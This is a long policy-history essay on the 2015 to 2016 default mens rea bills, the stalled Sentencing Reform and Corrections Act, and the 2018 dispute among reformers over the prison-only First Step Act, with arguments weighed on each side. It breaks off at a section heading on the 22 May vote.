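A default mens rea rule supplies a required state of mind wherever a criminal statute names none. Republicans proposed two such rules in November 2015. Jim Sensenbrenner of Wisconsin introduced the *Criminal Code Improvement Act of 2015* (H.R. 4002) in the House on 16 November. The House Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 November, the same day Hatch introduced the *Mens Rea Reform Act of 2015* (S. 2298) in the Senate.

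The House version is only a few lines long. It applies to an offence for which "no state of mind is required by law", and it has two parts:

1. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant acted knowingly.
2. If a reasonable person in the same situation would not have known, or had reason to believe, that the conduct was unlawful, the prosecutor must also prove that this defendant did know or have reason to believe it.

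So knowledge of the law matters only for obscure crimes. For example, federal law at the time forbade transporting water hyacinths. Few people would have guessed this, so a prosecutor would have had to show that a gardener charged with the crime had at least some reason to suspect it was illegal.

Hatch's bill was stricter and more complicated. It considered each element of an offence separately, an element being one of the facts that make up the crime. If the law stated no state of mind for an element, the prosecutor would have had to prove that the defendant acted "willfully", which the bill defined as knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Having reason to suspect that it was unlawful would not have been enough. This rule would have applied to both unclear regulations and familiar crimes. If a statute named a state of mind without saying which elements it covered, that state of mind would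 have applied to all of them, unless Congress plainly meant otherwise.

Hatch's bill also had exceptions, which some critics overlooked. It did not apply to elements that only give federal courts jurisdiction, such as the requirement that goods cross a state line, or to conduct that a reasonable person would know poses an "imminent and substantial danger to life or limb". Congress could still create strict liability crimes, but it had to make that intention clear, and leaving out a mental state requirement would not be enough.

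### A contaminated melon under three rules

The Justice Department's favourite example was a listeria outbreak that killed at least 33 people and put 147 in hospital. It came from cantaloupes that a fruit distributor had failed to clean properly. Shipping adulterated food, which includes contaminated food, is a federal misdemeanour, and the statute does not specify a state of mind.

Under existing law, a prosecutor has to prove that the melons were contaminated, that they entered interstate commerce and that the defendant was responsible for shipping them. A grower who believed the melons were clean is still guilty. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Park* (1975), a case about rodents in a food warehouse, that an executive who had the power to prevent the violation and did not is also guilty.

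H.R. 4002 would have made the prosecutor prove that the grower acted knowingly. The bill does not specify which facts the grower must know, but the contamination is presumably one of them. If so, a careless grower would be innocent, but one who suspected contamination and refused to test might still be guilty under the rule on deliberate ignorance. The second part of the test would probably not apply, since any reasonable person in the business knows that selling poisonous fruit is illegal.

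Hatch's bill would have required proof that the grower knew the shipment was unlawful, which in practice meant knowing about the contamination. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the grower knew about the interstate element, and might try to avoid the whole rule by arguing that shipping tainted fruit is obviously dangerous to life. Defence lawyers would answer that a reasonable person would not recognize rinsing melons badly as an imminent danger, and a court would have to decide.

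A careless grower is therefore guilty today and would probably have avoided conviction under either bill. A grower who knew about the listeria would have been guilty under all three rules, though Hatch's bill would have let the grower argue ignorance of food law. Regulators could still have imposed civil fines in every case.

Stephen Saltzburg, a law professor who spoke for the American Bar Association, used the same statute to argue the opposite point. He told the senators that if he drove a melon to his mother in Philadelphia on a hot day and it spoiled on the way, he would have committed the same crime as the distributor. He did not expect anyone to prosecute him, but he did not think he should have to rely on that.

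### The arguments for a default rule

Edwin Meese, Reagan's Attorney General, made the fullest case for both bills. Meese (2016), in *The Adequacy of Criminal Intent Standards in Federal Prosecution*, starts from the idea that a person who takes somebody else's coat by mistake is not a thief. He argues that protecting people who make such mistakes matters more now than when nearly all crimes were obviously wrong, because people can now go to prison for breaking rules they have never heard of. His examples are Bobby Unser, a racing driver prosecuted for taking a snowmobile onto protected federal land when he was lost in a blizzard, and Wade Martin, an Alaskan fisherman who sold ten sea otters to a buyer he wrongly believed to be a Native Alaskan. The sale would have been legal if he had been right.

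Meese also relied on a 2010 study from Heritage and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. It found that 57 percent of the nonviolent offences proposed in Congress in 2005 and 2006 had inadequate intent requirements, and that a quarter had none. But most bills never become law, so the figures are better evidence of careless drafting than of how many people the government convicts without proof of intent.

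NACDL, the defence lawyers' association, supported the House bill in a letter, *The Criminal Code Improvement Act of 2015* (2015), arguing that the law should punish only people who meant to commit the crime. Its support matters because its members defend poor clients as well as executives. Mark Holden, the Koch Industries lawyer, argued that sentencing reform helps people who are in prison for too long and mens rea reform helps people who should never have been imprisoned.

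Lee made a different argument, that Congress should write the criminal law itself. When a statute doesn't specify the state of mind a crime requires, judges and prosecutors fill the gap. Lee thought Congress should fill it instead, with a default that resolves the doubt in favour of the accused. If the default turned out to be ridiculous for some crime, Congress could change it. This is probably the best argument for a default rule, because it does not depend on showing that many innocent people are in prison.

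### The arguments against it

Leslie Caldwell, who ran the Justice Department's Criminal Division, was the main opposing witness when the committee considered the question on 20 January 2016. She objected mainly that one rule could not suit thousands of different crimes. She expected defendants to litigate over whether the rule applied to their offence, which elements it covered and whether it replaced decades of court decisions. She also thought the rule would protect senior executives, who rarely handle the accounts themselves and whose knowledge is hard to prove.

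Her most vivid examples were about terrorists and child abusers, but the text of the bills contradicts some of them. She told the committee that prosecutors might have to prove that the men who attacked Mumbai in 2008 knew some of their victims were American. Durbin repeated the point. According to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Adequacy of Criminal Intent Standards in Federal Prosecutions* (2016), Saltzburg corrected them both, although he too opposed Hatch's bill. He said the victims' nationality is a jurisdictional element, which the bill exempts. The exception for obvious danger to life would very likely have covered the attack as well.

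The child pornography example is harder to dismiss. A person who produces it is guilty today even without knowing that the child was under 18, as every federal appeals court to consider the question has held. The child's age has nothing to do with jurisdiction, and none of the bill's other exceptions clearly covers it. Meese assured the committee that the bill would not affect such cases, but he did not name a provision that would exclude them.

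Meese was also too reassuring about strict liability. He testified that a default rule would leave existing strict liability crimes alone. That is true where Congress wrote strict liability into the statute. But the food law imposes strict liability because Congress didn't specify a mental state, and under Hatch's bill that omission would no longer have been enough to create strict liability.

The coalition's progressive partners were more concerned about corporate crime than about the terrorists Caldwell had mentioned. In a letter to the committee opposing Hatch's bill, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argued that poor and minority communities suffer most when companies pollute or sell unsafe products. It said that people convicted of regulatory crimes make up 0.08 percent of federal prisoners, which would be about 150 people, and asked Congress to start with the SRCA's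 inventory.

The Center for American Progress made a similar case in *Three Ways Congressional Mens Rea Proposals Could Allow White Collar Criminals to Escape Prosecution*. It warned that executives would have a reason to stay ignorant of the law and of what their companies were doing. It also claimed that the House bill would in effect make prosecutors prove that defendants knew the law, and gave the example of a peanut company whose products had poisoned more than 700 people. This claim overlooks the condition in the second part of the test, since a reasonable person knows that it is illegal to ship food tainted with salmonella.

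The ACLU did not support the House bill, but it did not campaign against it either, because it thought a narrower reform might be useful. Jeffery Robinson, its deputy legal director, wanted to see which laws would change before taking a position. He told HuffPost in November 2015 that he had seen no evidence of over-incarceration among white-collar defendants. Anthony Romero, the ACLU's director, pointed out that a seemingly neutral rule would have unequal effects, since intent is easy to prove in most drug and property cases and very hard to prove in financial and environmental ones.

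### Whether it was mainly a gift to corporations

Koch Industries, which had been prosecuted in the Corpus Christi benzene case, was backing a bill that would make environmental prosecutions harder to bring. This raised suspicion about the company's motives, and Whitehouse asked whether the whole sentencing effort had been a "Trojan horse" for mens rea reform.

The history does not support the idea that the mens rea proposal was a trick. Heritage and the defence lawyers had been working on mens rea reform for years, the House had set up a task force on it in 2013, and Hatch had called for it on the Senate floor a month before the committee vote. Two prominent Black Democrats, John Conyers and Sheila Jackson Lee, were among the House bill's sponsors. Holden also told HuffPost that Koch would not block other reforms if the final bill left mens rea out, which he would have been unlikely to offer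 if mens rea had been Koch's only aim.

Whatever the motive for the change, the critics have the better evidence about its effect. Caldwell agreed that most strict liability statutes deal with public health and safety, where companies are often defendants. It is harder to prove what a corporation knew than what a robber knew, because the knowledge is spread among many people. John Malcolm, who ran Heritage's legal centre and supported the change, conceded that some corporate "fat cats" might benefit.

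Supporters replied that large companies need the protection least, because they employ lawyers to keep track of the rules, while a plumber or a fisherman does not. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the bills, gave figures that lend this some support. The government prosecutes about 2,100 regulatory crimes a year, and only about 250 corporations for crimes of any kind. So even if every corporate case were a regulatory one, individuals would outnumber corporations by more than seven to one. The figures do not show how many of those individuals were executives, and without that nobody could say who would have gained most.

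The supporters' stories did not settle the dispute either. Hatch told the committee about a former client, a dry cleaner with little English who had faced trial over his tax returns. But one of the charges was willfully filing false returns, which already required proof of intent, and the man was acquitted. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, described an engineer at a military retirement home who was convicted after diverting a sewage backup, as staff there had done for 20 years. Grassley replied that there was more to the case and put court documents into the record to challenge such anecdotes in general.

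The American Bar Association held that nobody should go to prison without proof of some guilty state of mind, even if only negligence, but it did not apply this rule to organizations. Whitehouse said he would see the matter quite differently if the sponsors exempted corporations and helped only people like Unser. Hatch said he wanted to protect the corporate world too. His principle is defensible, but by holding to it he gave up the easiest way to answer the suspicion that the reform was for corporations.

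Grassley suggested that another compromise, a default rule for future crimes only, might be worth discussing, since Congress would know what it was affecting. Saltzburg saw some merit in this because it would force Congress to debate intent each time it created a crime. Caldwell rejected it, partly because Congress constantly amends old statutes and nobody would know whether an amended version counted as new. Weissman disliked it too. Meese said the inventory of crimes was impossible to compile. Saltzburg said he and the Justice Department had worked out that morning how to do it in six months, by posting the known crimes on a website and inviting law schools to fill the gaps.

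The sides disagreed mostly about tactics. Meese thought that if Congress passed sentencing reform first, mens rea reform "will die", and Hatch admitted that it was very unlikely to pass alone. They held out for a fuller bill, refusing to support a partial one. Grassley asked Meese why, if mens rea bills were so good, their supporters had to hold an unrelated bill hostage. Lee, who sponsored both measures, said he would vote for the SRCA without mens rea.

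### Why the Senate never voted

In January 2016, Bob Goodlatte, the Virginia Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, said that a deal without mens rea was "not going anywhere in the House of Representatives". The Washington Examiner's *‘Mens rea’ fight threatens to derail criminal justice reform* (2016) reported both his warning and Cornyn's fear that adding anything to the SRCA would sink it.

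By February the argument in the Senate had shifted to whether the bill was too lenient. Tom Cotton called the SRCA "a massive social experiment in criminal leniency" and claimed that it would release thousands of violent felons, a claim the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker found misleading. He and Sessions brought federal prosecutors to speak to congressional staff, and Hatch and Perdue issued statements against the bill, according to The Day's *Conservative opposition threatens criminal justice overhaul*.

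The sponsors made concessions anyway. Natalie Johnson's *Why Proponents Are Struggling to Salvage Bipartisan Criminal Justice Reform* (2016) describes two of the changes under discussion that month. One would restore the 15-year minimum for armed career criminals. The other would stop people who had carried a gun during a violent or drug crime from seeking shorter sentences retroactively. Grassley, Durbin and their allies presented a revised bill with new cosponsors on 28 April (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Senators Announce New Provisions & Cosponsors to Bipartisan Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act*, 2016).

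Cotton still opposed the bill in May, when he argued that it was "simply impossible" to make sentences less severe and less certain without increasing crime, and warned of a possible new crime wave. The Washington Times (2016) reported Grassley's reply that the attack was uninformed and that police chiefs and county sheriffs supported the bill. In September Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky Republican who controlled the Senate's schedule as majority leader, ruled out a vote after the election, telling reporters that the issue was "very divisive in my conference".

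Goodlatte's demand does not explain the Senate bill's failure well. The bill never reached the House, so the House never had a chance to block it. The sponsors spent the spring making concessions on guns and violence, which suggests they thought those objections were losing them votes. McConnell did not mention mens rea when he explained his decision. Cornyn, his deputy and the party's vote counter, had expected the two chambers to settle the mens rea dispute in final negotiations.

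Giving in on mens rea probably would not have rescued the bill either. Three of the five Republicans who voted against the SRCA in committee, Hatch, Cruz and Perdue, sponsored the mens rea bill. But Hatch also complained that the SRCA's authors were focused on "letting convicted criminals out of jail", and Meese thought it cut too many mandatory minimums. Adding a default mens rea rule might not have won them over, and it would have put Democratic votes at risk. Leahy and Whitehouse, who had both helped write or sponsor the SRCA, firmly opposed the addition, as did the Obama administration.

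Two years later the House passed the First Step Act with no mens rea provision while Goodlatte still chaired the Judiciary Committee, and Hatch, Cruz and Perdue voted for it in the Senate. This shows that the demand was negotiable, though they might not have yielded in 2016, before a Republican president wanted the bill.

The opposition from Cotton and Sessions explains more of the SRCA's failure, but they did not have the votes to defeat it. With 46 senators in the Democratic caucus, supporters would have needed about 14 Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and they had won over six of the eleven on the Judiciary Committee alone. Only a few conservatives attacked the bill in public, but they could make other Republicans uncomfortable about supporting it, since a senator who voted yes might later have to answer for a murder committed by a released prisoner.

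In a newspaper article preserved by News Sniffer, Cornyn later said that McConnell had been unwilling to bring up a subject that "split our caucus" so soon before an election. According to the same article, most people believed the bill would have passed easily. Power Line, a conservative blog that opposed the SRCA, gave a similar account. It credited Sessions and Cotton with leading the resistance, and McConnell with letting the argument continue until it was clear that Republicans had no consensus.

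McConnell's other reason, shortage of time, is weaker. He was right that the Senate would have only about three weeks after the election, but the bill had been ready since October 2015. Morning Consult's *Spending Gridlock Breathes Life Into Criminal Justice Effort* (2016) reported in April that a deadlock over spending bills had improved the criminal justice bill's chances, presumably because it left room in the schedule. Cotton had helped cause the deadlock with an amendment about buying heavy water from Iran.

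The evidence best supports a combination of the second and third explanations. Cotton and Sessions divided the Republicans, the election made the division look politically damaging, and McConnell could avoid it by doing nothing. The mens rea dispute reduced goodwill and gave him one more reason to doubt that a vote would lead to a law. But the House also had problems that had little to do with the Senate. Paul Ryan, the Speaker, wanted to pass a reform and had planned to begin in September. When that month came, he said many of his members "just have not looked into this issue well enough", according to a HuffPost report on the bill's collapse. The mens rea bill also stalled. The committee that had approved it in November 2015 did not formally send it to the full House until 23 December 2016, days before that Congress ended.

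The dispute helped the coalition in one way, by teaching the progressive groups that they could refuse their partners' extra demand. Koch had said publicly that it would accept a bill without a mens rea provision, and it kept its word over the next two years.

### Mens rea since 2016

Hatch introduced a new version of his bill in October 2017, the same month Grassley reintroduced the SRCA. Hatch's new bill got no further than his first. The First Step Act contains neither a default rule nor the inventory. Members of both parties have since proposed the inventory as a separate bill, the Count the Crimes to Cut Act, including in 2025.

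The Supreme Court did part of what Hatch wanted, though in cases against individuals rather than corporations. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), it held that to convict someone of having a gun illegally, prosecutors must prove he knew he belonged to a group barred from having one. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), it held that to convict a doctor of unlawful prescribing, they must prove he knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorized. Both statutes already named a state of mind, and the Court extended it to a further element of the crime, much as Hatch's bill would have done.

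Trump addressed the regulatory side of the problem in an executive order of 9 May 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*. It states that the government generally disfavours criminal enforcement of regulations, especially those that impose strict liability. It gave agencies a year to list every regulation they can enforce with criminal penalties, along with the state of mind each one requires. Agencies also had to examine whether they have the authority to adopt a default state-of-mind requirement for their own rules. Officials deciding whether to refer a case for prosecution are to consider whether the person knew the conduct was unlawful, which is close to the second part of the House bill. Several agencies published guidance on such referrals that summer.

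The order gives supporters of a default rule some of what they failed to get from Congress, without any sentencing reform attached. It is much weaker than a statute, because a later president can revoke it and a defendant cannot use it in court to demand proof of intent. It covers crimes that agencies define in regulations but not those that Congress wrote into statutes, so the grower who unknowingly ships a contaminated melon is still guilty of a crime.

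## The prison-only bill and the split among reformers, 2017 to May 2018

Donald Trump won the 2016 election on a law-and-order message and chose Jeff Sessions, who had helped stop the SRCA, as his Attorney General. Hopwood recalls that in January 2017 most federal reformers expected to spend four years on the defensive. For three decades Congress had mostly created new crimes and lengthened sentences, and Republicans now controlled both chambers and the White House.

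Sessions soon directed federal prosecutors to seek longer prison terms. FreedomWorks and Mark Holden of Koch Industries both publicly criticized the policy on 12 May 2017. Hopwood points out that in earlier years only groups on the left would have challenged the Justice Department this way. Conservative reformers still supported reform after the election, but they needed an ally inside the administration.

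### Kushner and Rollins

Jared Kushner was in his early twenties, studying law and business, when his father went to prison for crimes that included tax evasion and witness tampering. He says in AP's *Kushner credited for pushing rare bipartisan bill* that the experience left him feeling "so helpless". Within months of Trump's inauguration, he was holding meetings in Congress about criminal justice reform, which had never been part of the campaign.

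In February 2018 Brooke Rollins joined the Office of American Innovation, a White House unit that Jared Kushner ran. She had led the Texas Public Policy Foundation, the think tank that launched the conservative campaign Right on Crime, so the campaign now had one of its own people in the White House.

According to AP, Kushner worked with the Koch network, the ACLU, the Brennan Center, law enforcement groups, Republican governors, Van Jones and the reality television star Kim Kardashian West. The governors provided identity vouching aimed at Trump. Holly Harris, by then director of the Justice Action Network, thought they were critical because they could tell him that similar reforms had reduced crime in their own states.

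AP collected these tributes in December 2018, when the Senate was about to vote and nobody had much reason to be critical. The article dates few of the meetings. Anthony Romero of the ACLU recalled that when he first met Kushner, in the summer, he called an earlier version of the bill "anemic". If he meant the summer of 2018, the House had already voted, and the ACLU was commenting on a bill that the White House had chosen without it.

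Kushner and House Republicans said they left out sentencing reform because Trump would not sign a bill that included it, The Hill's *Democrats urge colleagues to oppose prison reform bill* reported in May 2018. According to the Brennan Center, Republican leaders also thought conservatives would never accept the SRCA's sentencing provisions. That belief was reasonable after 2016. Cotton had attacked the SRCA as lenient, and a bill about job training and drug treatment gave him less to attack.

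Many early supporters outside government made the same calculation. *The First Step is Actually the Next Step*, a Cardozo Law Review article critical of them, describes them as satisfied with prison reform because they did not expect Trump or a Republican Congress to accept anything more. Hopwood, who was advising the White House, writes that some people there had always planned to add sentencing reform once the bill passed the House. That may be true, but he published this after sentencing reform had passed, and an outside group in May 2018 could hardly have relied on an unannounced plan.

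The Justice Department opposed both sentencing reform and the prison-only bill. On 14 February 2018 it wrote to Grassley, who had reintroduced the SRCA with Durbin, and called the bill a "grave error". His committee approved the SRCA the next day with 16 votes, six of them from Republicans. After the House vote, the department also sent a letter against the prison-only bill, even though that bill left out sentencing reform. FreedomWorks' *DOJ Overtly Attempts to Undermine President Trump’s Prison Reform Agenda* called the letter "an act of desperation".

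Mark Inch, the director of the Bureau of Prisons, resigned that May. The New York Times, in an article that Hopwood cites, reported that a turf war between Kushner and Sessions had driven him out. His departure was awkward for the bill's supporters because the Bureau would have to run nearly everything the bill created.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

The bill began as the Prison Reform and Redemption Act, which Doug Collins introduced in 2017. The White House brokered a bipartisan version early in 2018, and the sponsors renamed it the First Step Act after adding improvements such as free sanitary products for women in prison. It already contained the risk assessment system, earned-time credit, the increase in good-time credit and the limits on shackling. It authorized $50 million a year for five years, according to *Jeffries Bipartisan Prison Reform Bill Advances in the House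 of Representatives* (Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, 2018). It did not change mandatory minimums, the safety valve or old crack sentences. The House Judiciary Committee (2018) approved it 25 to 5 on 9 May.

Most of the organized support for the bill came from conservative and evangelical groups, including FreedomWorks, Right on Crime, Prison Fellowship, Americans for Tax Reform and the National Association of Evangelicals. FAMM also supported it, as did #cut50, the most prominent progressive group to back it. At a White House summit on prison reform on 18 May, Trump urged the two chambers to "work out their differences", a remark FreedomWorks quoted in *Key Vote YES on the FIRST STEP Act, H.R. 5682*.

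Opposition on the left grew quickly. Sixty-four other groups joined the Leadership Conference in *Vote “No” on H.R. 3356, the Prison Reform and Redemption Act*, a letter against the earlier version of the bill. Seventy-four joined it in *Vote “No” on The FIRST STEP Act* (2018), which it sent to the House Judiciary Committee on 8 May. On 21 May it sent the whole House another letter with the same title, joined by 108 groups, including the ACLU, the NAACP, Human Rights Watch and the Brennan Center.

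Some critics were harder to dismiss as partisan. Law Enforcement Leaders to Reduce Crime and Incarceration, a bipartisan group of more than 200 current and former police chiefs, sheriffs and prosecutors, liked much of the bill but did not want it to pass without sentencing reform. The union representing 33,000 federal prison workers opposed the bill and supported the SRCA, partly because fewer prisoners would make its members' jobs safer.

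Democrats in Congress fought about the bill in public. On 17 May, Senators Durbin, Cory Booker and Kamala Harris and Representatives John Lewis and Sheila Jackson Lee told fellow Democrats in a letter that it would be "a step backwards" and that they were "unwilling to support flawed prison reform legislation that does not include sentencing reform". Jeffries replied the next day with a seven-page letter, calling theirs "riddled with factual inaccuracies". The Hill's *Dem lawmaker spars with own party over prison reform* reported the exchange. Keith Ellison, the deputy chairman of the Democratic National Committee, had backed the bill that week.

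The coalition of 2015 had therefore split, mostly between right and left but also within the left. FreedomWorks, which had spent years working with Booker's allies, accused both Booker and Cotton of trying to tamper with the House vote. Booker thought the bill did far too little, while Cotton objected to any reduction in time in prison.

### The objections and the replies

The opponents' main complaint was that the bill left out sentencing reform. Programmes and credits do not change how many people go to prison or how long their sentences are, so the Leadership Conference argued that only sentencing reform could substantially reduce the prison population. The Sentencing Project (2018) warned that without it, overcrowding would continue and divert resources from the programmes the bill was meant to expand. The Brennan Center wrote in a May letter that "no unnecessarily long prison sentence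 will be shortened". It attached the letter to *FIRST STEP Act (S. 2795) & Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act* (2018), which it sent to the Senate leaders in July.

This was true of sentences, but the increase in good-time credit would have let most prisoners leave a little earlier. Supporters said this change alone would help at least 4,000 people. The Leadership Conference objected that the figure came from a calculation more than a decade old. However, a footnote in its letter of 8 May dates the Bureau's estimate, of about 3,900 early releases in the first year, to December 2011. Still, 4,000 was only about 2 percent of federal prisoners. The Brennan Center cited an estimate that the SRCA's wider safety valve would help 2,100 people every year.

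Few supporters of the prison-only bill denied that sentencing reform mattered, but they doubted that it could pass. Most of the other arguments about the bill depended on whether sentencing reform could pass.

#### Who could earn credit

The House bill listed 48 exclusions from earned-time credit, 20 fewer than the final Act. The Leadership Conference pointed out that the exclusions covered some drug and immigration offences, and that people convicted of offences in those two categories made up 53.3 percent of federal prisoners. This makes the exclusions look broader than they were, because the bill excluded only certain offences in each category. The better argument was that nearly all the excluded prisoners would be released one day, and that the public would be safer if they had a reason to take part in programmes first.

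Hopwood agrees that the exclusions make the public less safe, because fewer people convicted of violent crimes will leave prison rehabilitated. He defends them as necessary to get a bill passed. Many House members, including some Democrats, quickly accepted the list of exclusions while advocates were still trying to shorten it. He also says that early release for people about to be deported had no chance of passing. JustLeadershipUSA, which trains people who have been through the justice system to be leaders, saw the same provisions as a reason to reject the bill, because they further entrenched anti-immigrant politics.

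Durbin and his colleagues went further and said the bill would keep some prisoners out of the programmes altogether. Jeffries called this false, and he seems to have been right. Prisoners on the list could still attend classes and earn smaller rewards, such as more phone calls and visits, but not credit towards leaving prison early.

#### What the credit was worth

Even eligible prisoners might have gained little from the credits, which would move them to a halfway house or home confinement without shortening their sentences. The Leadership Conference noted that the Bureau had recently cut its halfway house contracts and rarely used home confinement, and that a warden could still refuse a transfer. The Bureau's residential drug programme, by contrast, took up to a year off a sentence, and 5,000 people were waiting for a place. The Leadership Conference wanted every prisoner, at any risk level,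 to earn ten days off the sentence for every thirty days of programmes.

It estimated that the government would save $100 million if one prisoner in nine earned 60 days of real time off in a year. This is roughly right if a prisoner costs about $36,000 a year, as the Cardozo article says. One ninth of 180,000 prisoners is 20,000 people, and 60 days each comes to almost 3,300 years of imprisonment, or about $118 million. The real savings would be smaller, since a prison with a few empty beds still needs nearly the same staff.

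Hopwood and several reform groups had also asked Congress for more time off sentences, but they found little support for it, especially among conservatives. So he supported the credits as a second-best option. A prisoner who goes home with an ankle monitor can at least live with their family and sleep without fear of assault.

Supporters had a weaker answer to the objection that the bill lacked funding. The $50 million a year came to less than $300 per federal prisoner, and Congress had not appropriated it. The prison workers' union said the Bureau's budget already eliminated 1,100 positions, and called the bill an unfunded mandate. But this objection applied almost equally to the SRCA, whose prison reforms would also have needed money.

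#### The risk score

The House bill gave the Attorney General 180 days to adopt the risk assessment system. Each prisoner's score would affect how quickly they earned credits and whether they could use them. The Leadership Conference made three arguments against this.

Its first argument was that the scores would be inaccurate. It cited research in which a risk tool predicted reoffending no better than random people recruited online. It also cited an assessment of the tool used by federal probation officers, which found that police did not rearrest 58 percent of the people it rated high risk. A tool can be wrong about most of the people it rates high risk and still be useful for deciding who needs help, if nearly everyone it rates low risk avoids rearrest. But such a score is a much weaker justification for keeping someone in prison.

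The groups also argued that the scores would be racially biased. They cited ProPublica's investigation of a tool used in Florida, saying the tool was wrong twice as often about Black people as about white people. ProPublica's narrower finding was that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate of white defendants, though its overall accuracy was similar for both groups. But this kind of error would matter most under the First Step Act, because a prisoner wrongly rated high risk would stay in prison longer. The groups added that such scores rely heavily on criminal history, which partly reflects where police make arrests, and on factors such as work history and family ties, which prisoners can hardly improve while in prison.

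The groups' other argument was that Sessions would choose the tool, and they feared he might reuse the Bureau's existing system for assigning prisoners to security levels. The prison workers' union trusted that system, which the Bureau had refined over many years, and thought a hasty replacement might put officers in danger.

Hopwood replies that the Act requires an independent review of the tool, which should help catch and correct racial disparities. This is a fair defence of the law Trump signed, but a weaker one of the House bill. The Leadership Conference complained on 21 May that the bill did not require independent testing before the government adopted the tool. Given the evidence available that month, the critics were right to ask for more safeguards.

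#### Electronic monitoring

JustLeadershipUSA also argued that the bill, by sending people home under surveillance, would allow the government "to expand mass supervision into communities". Michelle Alexander, who wrote *The New Jim Crow*, made a similar argument about electronic monitoring in the New York Times in November 2018. She took no public position on the First Step Act, but found it hard to call "e-incarceration" progress.

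Hopwood answers that the bill did not introduce any of this. The federal system already used halfway houses and home confinement, and most federal judges already imposed supervised release after prison. This reply is convincing for an individual prisoner. Someone who spends the last six months of a sentence at home with a monitor would otherwise have spent them in a cell, so the government supervises that person for no longer than before. The worry makes more sense as a prediction that judges and legislators might later start to monitor people they would otherwise have left alone, though nothing in the House bill required them to.

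This objection also fits badly with the Leadership Conference's complaint that the Bureau hardly used home confinement. If that was true and stayed true, the bill would have disappointed prisoners without turning neighbourhoods into prisons.

### When to accept a partial bill

Reformers face this choice whenever a government offers them part of what they want. Suppose prison reform is worth P to them and sentencing reform is worth S. If they accept the prison bill now, they have some chance *a* of winning sentencing reform later. If they refuse, they have some chance *r* of winning both in a fuller bill.

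Accept: P + (a × S)

Refuse: r × (P + S)

If sentencing reform is worth four times as much as prison reform (P = 1, S = 4) and reformers would have a 20 percent chance of winning it after a prison-only bill, accepting that bill is worth 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8. Refusing is worth 5*r*, where *r* is the chance of a fuller bill, so reformers should refuse only if they think that chance is above 36 percent.

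These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides disagreed about. The Brennan Center thought *r* was high, because it believed a sentencing bill would pass if Republican leaders allowed a vote. It thought *a* was low, and warned that the First Step Act would be "perhaps the only step". Hopwood thought nearly the reverse. The Leadership Conference doubted that P was positive, since it expected the bill to "do more harm than good". If that was right, reformers had little reason to accept the bill, however unlikely a better one was.

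Hopwood's best argument rests on time, which the formula leaves out. Waiting harms people in federal prison and their families, not the organizations that decide to wait.

In 2019 Hopwood proposed five questions for deciding whether a bill deserves support:

1. Does it increase fairness and public safety while reducing the use of prison?
2. Does it reduce racial disparities?
3. Do the people it directly affects support it?
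4. Is there a realistic chance of passing something better soon?
5. Will it lead to further reform?

He concluded that the final Act passed on every one. The House bill of May 2018 does much worse.

The bill narrowly passes the first test. It would have moved some people out of prison early without lengthening any sentences. In this respect it was better than the SRCA, which would have created new mandatory minimums. But its exclusions and rules on risk scores gave the least encouragement to the people most likely to commit another crime.

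Hopwood's evidence on racial disparities comes almost entirely from the sentencing provisions, which the House bill did not have. Of the people who could benefit from the retroactive crack provision, 89.1 percent are Black, as are 48.5 percent of those whom the wider safety valve would help. Removing those provisions leaves mainly the earned-time credit, which Hopwood expects to increase disparities because it excludes people facing deportation, most of whom are Hispanic. The exclusion of sex offenders, who are largely white, has the opposite effect. He admits that nobody can predict the overall effect, so the House bill did not pass this test.

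Hopwood has good evidence that most federal prisoners supported the Act. He exchanged emails with hundreds of them, and FAMM was in contact with 35,000. The few opponents he heard from mostly wanted the sentencing changes to be retroactive. But people already in prison care most about getting out, while the people who would gain most from shorter future sentences mostly do not yet know they will be convicted. Former prisoners also disagreed. #cut50's Topeka Sam, who had been in prison, spoke at the White House summit, while the National Council for Incarcerated and Formerly Incarcerated Women and Girls signed both of the Leadership Conference's May letters.

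The fourth question was the hardest to answer. Hopwood says that the groups opposing the Act could not name a better alternative that was politically feasible. They could name the SRCA, which had just won 16 votes in committee, but McConnell had refused to hold a vote on it in 2016 and had given no sign of changing his mind. In July 2018 the law professor Douglas Berman made Hopwood's argument more bluntly. He wrote that the leaders who had stalled broader reform would probably stay in office until at least 2020, so hoping for something better would leave prisoners and their families "waiting and waiting and waiting".

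The House bill was not certain to pass either. Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wanted sentencing reform in any bill, and so did Durbin. In May 2018 each bill had a powerful Republican senator in its way, so reformers who refused to back the House bill were giving up less than its supporters suggested. Those supporters often described the choice as one between a modest bill that could pass and a better one that could not.

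Hopwood's main evidence on further reform is that several states asked about copying the Act after it passed. Nobody deciding in May 2018 could have known this, and the states were asking about a law that, unlike the prison-only bill, included sentencing reform.

#### Whether a weak bill uses up the opening

The Brennan Center, which opposed the bill, called 2018 a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" and argued that passing the bill would let supporters congratulate themselves on "a job left unfinished". Hopwood also thinks such chances are rare, because Congress had not passed a prison reform bill since the Second Chance Act. But he concludes that if Congress acts only about once a decade, reformers should take whatever it offers.

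One plausible way a weak bill could use up the opportunity is that politicians lose interest once they have something to celebrate. The Fair Sentencing Act gave reformers some reason to fear this, since Congress took more than eight years to return to the prisoners it had left out. But the delay does not prove much, because Congress might have done nothing for them in any case. Berman doubted that the First Step Act would make much difference, arguing that a modest bill was unlikely to destroy any real political support for overhauling the system.

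The bill could also use up the opportunity by giving away the reformers' bargaining power, which seems the more serious risk. The White House wanted prison reform, and Senate Democrats wanted sentencing reform. Durbin's group had said it would accept prison reform as part of a broader package. Once Kushner had his bill, he would have much less reason to persuade Trump and reluctant Republicans to accept shorter sentences. Even someone who thought the prison bill a real improvement could therefore refuse to pass it alone, provided that the White House wanted it badly enough to accept sentencing reform in exchange.

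The argument was stronger in the Senate than in the House. House Republicans had enough votes to pass the bill without the progressive groups. In the Senate, supporters would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Grassley controlled the committee. A House member could therefore vote yes and leave it to the Senate to demand more. But the Leadership Conference worried that a large House vote for the bill would weaken the Senate's case for a fuller one.

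### The vote of 22 May

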